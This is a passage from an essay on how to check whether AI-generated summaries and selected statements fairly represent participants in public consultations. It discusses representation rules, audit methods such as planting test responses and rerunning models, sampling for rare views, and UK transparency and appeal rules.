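For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a further vote. Participants would rate each other's statements alongside the LLM's list, and the organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. The vote would catch many of the LLM's errors and let people object to the result before anyone used it.

### Comments about campus protests

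The simpler rule can also help to choose among comments that people have already written. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, tested it on data from Remesh, a platform where people answer open questions and vote on each other's answers. Two sessions, each with about 300 participants, had discussed campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, the researchers selected eight comments by three different scores, first without the rule and then with it:

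| Comments selected for | Lists that passed without the rule | People with no approved comment, without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 30% | 18% | 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 50% | 15% | 4% |
| Constructive tone, as judged by software | 100% | 4% | 2% |

In a session of 300 people, the most-approved list would leave about 54 with nothing they approved of, and the rule would reduce that number to about 15. Without the rule, the total score averaged only 5% higher for approvals and 6% higher for approval across political groups.

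The tone score was 18% higher without the rule, but a platform could satisfy the rule without lowering the score. Every tone-based list already passed, so the original list was also the best one that the rule allowed. The lower score came from the quick approximate method that the researchers used to build the new lists. Anyone using such a method can avoid an unnecessary loss by first checking whether the existing list passes.

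One or two comments satisfied the rule on every question, leaving at least six of the eight places open. Hafid and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the balanced rule. In their own comparison, using six of the Remesh questions, choosing the most approved comments on controversial questions represented people about as well as choosing at random, or worse. The most popular comments tend to share the same supporters, as A to E do in the high-street example.

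### Agreement between opposed groups

The middle row of the table describes a "bridging" rule, which favours statements that people in opposed groups like. Polis and Remesh use such rules, and the social media platform X uses one to select fact-checking notes written by its users. A common version splits people into groups and scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group.

Suppose a town has 50 drivers and 50 cyclists, and the council again wants five comments. Ten drivers and ten cyclists approve the same five mild comments about courtesy. The other 40 drivers approve only a comment asking for a wider road, and the other 40 cyclists approve only one asking for a bike lane. Each mild comment scores 20%, since a fifth of each group approves it. The road and bike lane comments score zero, because nobody in the opposite group approves them. The bridging rule therefore selects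 the five mild comments, and 80 of the 100 people approve none of them.

Justified representation would require both the road and the bike lane comments, which leaves three of the five places for comments about courtesy. The total bridging score falls from 100 to 60, so it is 5/3 as high without the rule. Revel and colleagues prove that this ratio is at most *k*/(*k* − *g*) for a list of *k* comments, if everyone belongs to one of *g* groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve. The example reaches this limit, which falls as the list gets longer, to 8/6 for two groups and eight comments.

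Which rule is better depends on what the council says about the list. The mild comments are a reasonable place to start negotiations. But if the council presents them as what residents think, it hides the dispute from whoever has to decide about the road.

Bridging rules also require someone to define the opposing groups, usually by their politics. A group that cuts across those lines, such as wheelchair users among both drivers and cyclists, is not considered separately. Justified representation doesn't require groups to be defined in advance, because it applies to every group whose members agree on something. However, it doesn't favor statements that appeal to opposing groups, so it is poorly suited to finding common ground.

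In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud called generative social choice the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. They also pointed out that any such tool enforces a particular account of what representation is. A ministry that adopts one should acknowledge that it has taken a position on what representation is.

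### Which questions reach the experts

In a deliberative poll, small groups propose questions for a panel of experts. There is time for only 5 to 15 questions, and a moderator usually chooses which ones to ask. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) checked how well the chosen questions represented participants in 12 panels from three past polls, on American political reform and on AI.

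The measure is the size of the largest group whose members would all have been better served by some other question, divided by *n*/*k*. A list passes if the result is below 1. In one panel, 57 people had proposed questions and the experts answered eight, so *n*/*k* was 57/8, or 7.1 people. The moderator's list scored 0.84, which means the largest such group had six members.

| How the questions were chosen | Panels that passed, out of 12 | Range of scores |
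|---|---|---|
| By the moderator | 6 | 0.74 to 2.23 |
| At random (average of 100 lists) | 0 | 1.08 to 1.46 |
| GPT-4o wrote them (average of 100 lists) | 9 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| GPT-4o wrote them (best of 100 lists) | 12 | 0.28 to 0.58 |
| A program chose the best set of participants' own questions | 12 | 0.24 to 0.53 |

The worst score came from an international panel on chatbots, where the moderator's list left out a group of about 60 people, more than twice the threshold. In two of the 12 panels, however, the moderator's list scored better than GPT-4o's average list. An organiser who uses the first list an LLM writes may therefore get a worse result than a person would have given, so it is safer to generate many lists and check them.

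The comparison is somewhat unfair to moderators. De and colleagues couldn't observe which questions people cared about, so they assumed that a person values a question according to how closely its text embedding matches that of the question she proposed. The program in the last row optimised exactly this measure, and the best GPT-4o list was chosen by it. A moderator may have dropped a popular question because the briefing papers already answered it, and the audit would count that as a failure. When De and colleagues tested the embeddings on pairs of questions from the website Quora, a pair that people had marked as duplicates scored higher than a pair they hadn't about 87% of the time. They didn't ask poll participants whether the chosen questions represented them.

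Using participants' own questions also lets people recognize their own words, an advantage the scores don't measure. In the six panels where the program did better than GPT-4o's best list, organisers' only reason to prefer the LLM would have been speed, since they may have only minutes between the small-group discussions and the expert panel.

De and colleagues have built the audit into Stanford University's online deliberation platform. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people had used the platform by 2025. A moderator can now see a list's score before using it, and can tell participants which of them asked something similar.

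### Who can still go unheard

All these tests require data on what people approve of. Grossi (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that nobody can read every comment in a large deliberation, so most of this data is missing. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) studies how to choose which comments to show people next, based on earlier votes. Remesh instead predicts the missing votes, and Revel and colleagues counted any prediction above 50% as approval. Suppose the software gives each of 40 people a 55% chance of approving a comment on the list. All 40 then count as having a comment they approve of on the list, although only about 22 would be expected to approve it.

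People can also approve a comment without caring about it. If all 100 residents approve "the high street should be pleasant", any list that includes this comment satisfies justified representation, whatever the other four comments are. The balanced rule is harder to satisfy with such a comment because each comment can represent only 20 people. The rule works better still if residents can give the comment a lukewarm rating instead of a simple yes.

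The tests take into account only those who participated. If only 12 of the 25 residents who want disabled parking had heard about the consultation, there would be 87 participants and a threshold of 17.4, so those 12 would have no claim. Fake accounts, however, would be counted as participants. Thirty fake accounts that all approve the same slogan would raise the threshold in the original example from 20 to 26, which would give the slogan a claim to a place on the list and leave the 25 real people without one.

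Finally, these tests give small groups no claim to representation, however good their point is. The eight people in the stove consultation who blamed traffic would have a claim only if the list had at least 13 statements. A lone engineer with a decisive objection would have one only if the list had as many statements as there were participants, so these tests don't replace a separate search for such comments.

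## Auditing an AI summary in practice

Most consultations collect no votes and end in a few pages of prose, so the formal rules for lists of statements don't apply to them. An auditor can still check the summary against the responses. If the agency lets her run the system again, she can also change the responses and see how this affects the summary.

### Tracing claims back to responses

The auditor splits the summary into separate claims, lists the responses that support each one, and compares the count with the wording. This catches wrong quantifiers, such as "most respondents" for 12 people out of 100. She should decide what "most", "many" and "some" mean before she starts, because after an hour of counting she can easily come to think of 12 people as "many".

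Claims without a quantifier need the same check. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) calls these generics and gives the example "children like sweets", which could refer to some, most or all children. The study looked for summaries that contained a general conclusion when the original text did not. An auditor could check "residents want cleaner air" in the same way.

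Mahajan traced the 12 sentences in the two Canadian summaries. An LLM classified eight as directly stated by respondents and the other four as plausible inferences. It also flagged one sentence as reversing respondents' views. According to that sentence, respondents had emphasized critical thinking over narrow technical training, but in the closest responses, people wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace AI-focused training altogether. Most readers would probably call that softening, so a person should check such a verdict before anyone accuses a ministry of reversing respondents' views.

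Tracing starts from the summary, so it cannot find what the summary leaves out. Mahajan therefore also checked respondents' key phrases against the education summary and found only about 13% of them there, which he considered inconsistent with good-faith compression. But the responses contained 2,272 different key phrases and the six-sentence summary contained 30, so almost any text of that length would score low. The auditor needs a baseline, such as a summary of the same length written by a person.

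### Scoring coverage by group

To look for omissions more systematically, the auditor can score how well the summary covers each response, then compare scores across groups, such as supporters and opponents, age groups, or clusters of similar responses. She should report each group's average score and the share of its responses that get almost no coverage.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* and Mahajan's audit both used versions of this test. In Mahajan's data, 154 of the 2,392 people who responded on both Canadian topics fell below the coverage line both times. If the two outcomes were independent, the expected number would be about 54 (391 × 332 / 2,392). Short responses also tended to have lower coverage. Some people may therefore be poorly covered because of how they write, whatever the topic, so it makes sense to score short responses as a separate group, which an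 auditor might not think to do.

The scores are too rough to decide individual cases. Changing the embedding model moved 9 to 14% of Mahajan's respondents across the cutoff, and automated judges agree only moderately with people. Embeddings can also confuse opposites, since "exempt homes with no other heating" and "do not exempt homes with no other heating" share nearly all their words. A summary may therefore score high by mentioning a person's subject while reversing their opinion.

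### Removing, planting and rerunning

If a summary depends on what a group wrote, removing the group's responses should change it. To test this, the auditor runs the system several times with all the responses and several times without that group's. She repeats the runs because an LLM may word the same findings differently each time, and she can attribute a change to the removal only if it is larger than the differences between ordinary reruns. If it isn't, either the system ignored the group or other people made the same points, and she has to read some responses to find out which.

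In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested a predecessor of the Habermas Machine on groups of five. Without telling participants, they based some of the consensus statements on only three or four members' opinions, then had all five members rate them. On a seven-point scale, agreement with these statements was 0.47 points lower among the people left out than among those included (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The people left out rated the statements' quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

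The model is long out of date, so the size of the effect is mainly of historical interest. The contrast between the two ratings is still useful to auditors. People who were left out disagreed with the text more than those who were included, but they rated its quality about as highly. An agency that asks respondents only whether a summary is clear and well written will probably not discover whom it has omitted.

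In a group of five, each person supplies a fifth of the input, but removing one letter from 100,000 would rarely have a visible effect on the summary. An auditor of a large consultation therefore has to remove whole groups. Zaghouani proposes a more detailed version, which removes the likely sources of each clause and regenerates the clause to see whether it changes. He estimates that this would take two hours of computing for 5,000 participants and 18 hours for 50,000, with model fees for the whole process of about $80 and $800. He has not yet tested the proposal.

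An auditor can test more directly whether the system includes rare views by planting some. She copies the responses, adds letters expressing a view she has chosen, runs the system, and looks for that view in the summary. She can plant it in 10, 50 and then 300 letters out of 10,000 to find the smallest group that the system reliably reports. She also needs to try many views. Even if 20 planted views all appear in the summaries, the system could still be omitting 14% of such views, because a system with that omission rate would pass all 20 trials about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

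Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, used this method on artificial collections of conversations and news. They repeated particular insights across the documents, then checked whether each summary included them and cited the right sources. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored below 20% without a tool to find relevant documents first. Those scores are outdated, but an auditor can use the same design on any model.

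Consult's developers ran a similar test. According to DSIT, they generated responses with known themes from imaginary people, and found that spelling and grammar errors did little harm to the resulting list of themes. The eight traffic objectors would want to know how rare a theme could be before Consult missed it, but the record doesn't include that.

Planting test letters cannot reveal that a summary has omitted a view the auditor never thought of. Invented letters may also be clearer than real ones, so letters from an old consultation are better to plant. The auditor must keep all planted letters out of the official record, where they would be fake responses.

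The last way to test the system is to rerun it with different models and instructions, and with the responses in a different order. Najera and colleagues gave each of their four models five versions of the same instruction. GPT-5.4 produced from 196 to 288 themes, depending on the wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lists of themes overlapped by an average of 0.13 when the same model received different instructions, and 0.03 when the models differed. The measure compares exact labels, so some of the difference between lists is only in vocabulary. Still, an auditor who tries several instructions on one model would probably underestimate how much the results depend on the agency's choice of model.

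Evidence is mixed on whether the order of the inputs affects a summary. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which sorting tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found very little effect from putting left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news articles first, and the DeliberationBank study found no consistent effect either. The news study measured word overlap, which would hardly change if a summary lost one rare opinion. Shuffling the responses takes little effort, so an auditor may as well do it and check whether any views appear in some summaries but not others.

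Reruns cannot find errors that every model makes. All 18 models in the DeliberationBank study covered unusual opinions less well, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. Disagreement between models is more informative because it shows people which comments to read. Even with an expert's list of themes, Najera and colleagues' models split three or four ways on 156 comments, few enough for one person to read in a day.

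### Asking coders and participants

In double coding, two people independently assign themes to the same responses, and a third settles their disagreements. The auditor then compares the AI's themes with theirs. This can catch misreadings that automated scores miss, and how often the two people disagree shows how much accuracy it is reasonable to expect. In DSIT's test of Consult, the AI matched a senior adviser's themes only 62% of the time, but it scored about 95% on whether a response was relevant and 85% on whether it was for or against the proposal. Publishing only the 95% would make the tool look much better than it was.

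Coders should finish labelling before they see what the AI wrote. In a small test by Najera and colleagues, a human reader labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels, and then changed 21 of the original labels. Twelve of the changes adopted an idea that a model had suggested, and the other nine introduced ideas that neither the reader nor the models had offered in the first round. Seeing the AI's work can evidently help people think, but their revised labels are no longer an independent check.

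Two coders from the same department may share blind spots, and neither can be sure what a respondent meant. The auditor therefore sends a draft to some of the respondents, who know what they meant, and asks whether they can find their own opinion in it, whether the wording is fair, and what is missing. She should include people with low coverage scores, since a random selection would consist mostly of people whose views are common. Dembrane, the tool Consultation Guru describes, does a version of this while participants are still in the room.

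This test can detect softening and official language better than any of the others. It can also wrongly pass a bland summary, because nearly everyone can recognize themselves in "residents care about their neighbourhoods". It is better to ask whether a minister who read only the summary would know what the respondent wanted her to do. The auditor also should not assume that people who don't reply are satisfied, and the same applies to the many Habermolt users who never corrected their agents.

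### How many responses to read

Reading a random sample is a good way to check common views and a poor way to find rare ones. If a proportion *p* of respondents hold a view, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰:

| Share holding the view | Calculation | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.97²⁰⁰ | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.995²⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.999²⁰⁰ | 82% |

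In a consultation with 100,000 responses, if 0.5% of respondents hold a view, that is 500 people, and the auditor has more than a one in three chance of never seeing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, she would need to read about 600 responses, or about 3,000 if only 0.1% hold the view.

Auditors can find rare views much more efficiently by sampling where those views are likely to be. Suppose the auditor selects the 5,000 responses with the lowest coverage, the most disagreement between models, or the label "Other". Even if only 100 of the 500 people are in this smaller set, they make up 2% of it. A random sample of 200 responses from the set then has a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of including none of them, compared with 37% before.

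She should also read a random sample, because the selection may systematically overlook some views. The targeted sample also exaggerates how common rare views are, so after finding one she has to search all the responses to count how often it appears. She could also miss a rare view while reading, since at 20 seconds per response it is easy to pass over a single letter explaining that a ministry has misread its pollution data.

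### Disclosure, access and a list of omissions

Outsiders can run few of these tests without the agency's help. They need the exact model version, the full instructions, and a record of what officials changed afterwards to reproduce the agency's summary. The three stove summaries differed because of their instructions, so the model's name alone would explain very little.

In the UK, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that fall within the scope of a national register. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages other public bodies to do so, so most town councils don't have to. Consult's entry is fairly informative, since it names the model, describes each step and points to open-source code. But it describes only the tool, and an auditor also needs to know how officials used it in a particular consultation.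 The entry also dates from May 2025, when Consult had only a few test users. Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports that Consult has since supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. A short record attached to each summary would be more useful than one entry for all 38.

Auditors also need the original responses. Mahajan could check Canada's summaries because he had the participants' texts. But publishing everything may discourage people from writing frankly, especially about their health or their employer. An agency can publish responses with personal details removed and let the auditor read the full versions in confidence.

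It should also publish a list of what the summary leaves out. For the stove consultation, the list would need only one line: "Eight respondents said that the ministry should deal with traffic first." In a large consultation the list could have hundreds of items, and someone would have to choose which to print.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that such choices should follow a published rule. They set seven criteria, each with a test, for systems that select arguments for people to read before voting in online polls. For example, swapping the names of the people who wrote the arguments should not change the selection, and anyone should be able to recompute a past selection from public records. Voters should control the settings. The system should not interpret the arguments, so replacing every text with a code number should not change the selection either.

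One scoring rule gives each argument a score equal to its endorsements plus, by default, half the endorsements of any argument it supports or rebuts. In an example about extending night buses, 39 people endorse the objection that the subsidy would compete with school repairs. Only 12 endorse the argument that the extra buses would cost little because the city already owns them, but it scores 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5 because it rebuts the objection. A good answer to a popular argument can therefore score well even if few people have endorsed it.

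Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations with artificial voters. The arguments selected by the rule, which anyone can check, covered only about 3.5 percentage points less of the available reasons than a benchmark that had access to what each argument was about. But when every submission contained a real argument, random selection covered the reasons about equally well, so coverage alone is weak evidence for this rule. The rule did better than random selection when some submissions contained no reasons, and it was also better at putting a range of reasons near the top of the list.

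They treat their criteria as requirements that a system must meet before it can be used, like the secret ballot, which nobody defends as a more accurate measure of preferences. On this view, an opaque system should not be used in a binding vote, however well it performs. The argument is persuasive for binding votes, but the ban on interpreting content would rule out every LLM summary, including an advisory one that an official had checked carefully. For advice, it seems enough that outsiders can test the result. A ministry could still use a published rule to choose the quotations in its list of omissions, provided it had collected endorsements.

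### Who can object, and who checks

A respondent who finds a mistake needs somewhere to report it. Consult's register entry states that the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. Data protection law doesn't fill the gap. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that, since February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has given people rights to information, human intervention and challenge, but only for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The rights don't apply where a person is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. A minister who reads an AI summary and then decides on a stove ban is clearly involved, so a respondent whose letter the AI garbled could hardly rely on these rights.

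Zaghouani sets out a more specific procedure for challenging a clause. Participants would explain in up to 100 words how the clause misrepresents them. The system would offer two or three alternative wordings, and a person would handle any remaining disputes. Everyone would get three challenges per round, plus up to two more depending on how small their group was. Each member of a group with 6% of the participants would get 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.06), or nearly five. This would help small groups, but only if somebody had time to read the challenges. Zaghouani estimates that staff would already need more than 24 hours to review a process with 50,000 participants.

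Unlike Consult's evaluators, the auditor should not work for the agency or the team that built the tool. She should choose the samples and planted views herself, keep them secret until the summary is final, and be free to publish a bad result. In the UK it is unclear who would appoint her. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them.

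Keeping the audit test secret matters because agencies can learn to pass a test they know. Zaghouani warns that institutions may manipulate measures of diversity to simulate inclusion. A ministry could raise its coverage scores by adding a true but nearly useless sentence to every summary, such as "respondents also mentioned traffic, power cuts, disability and cost."

Reboot Democracy's broader standard for AI-assisted listening includes a clear connection between what people said and what the government decides. None of the tests above measures that connection, so the auditor would have to return after the decision and ask the agency which findings it acted on and why it rejected the others.

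| Rule or proposal | What it offers | Its main limit here |
|---|---|---|
| UK transparency register | A public record of a tool's model and method | Describes the tool, not each summary |
| Article 22C | Rights to information, human intervention and challenge | Covers only solely automated decisions |
| Reboot Democracy's criteria | Fidelity, plurality, traceability, contestability and a link to decisions | Agencies still need tests for each goal |
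| Zaghouani's framework | Removal tests, a challenge procedure and independent audit | Untested |
| Syed and colleagues' criteria | Seven conditions, each with a test | Would exclude any LLM summary |

### What a passed audit entitles a minister to claim

An audit could give a summary too much influence. A minister who previously cited "an AI summary" could now announce that independent experts had verified what the public wants, and a member of parliament who doubted it would seem to be arguing with the experts. Lazar and Manuali also demand procedures that everyone can see are fair, and a good audit result would not meet that demand because few citizens could follow the audit.

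Defenders of audits can reply that an audit shows whether a summary is faithful to the responses, not whether anyone is authorized to speak for the respondents. An auditor can confirm that 52 of 100 respondents supported the ban, but this gives nobody the right to speak for those 100 people, let alone for the country. Consultation Guru similarly says of tools like Dembrane that better analysis cannot make an unrepresentative group representative. Bakker and colleagues warned in 2022 that someone might present a consensus statement as unanimous, or use it to justify actions that it did not support.

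The reply is correct, but it depends on readers noticing the distinction, and a badge marked "independently audited" would encourage them to overlook it. Leaving summaries unaudited wouldn't solve the problem, since ministers can quote unaudited summaries too. It would be better for auditors to state the limit in the finding itself and avoid a single overall score. For the stove consultation, the auditor might write: "This summary accurately reports the views of 100 people who chose to respond. It does not show what other residents think."
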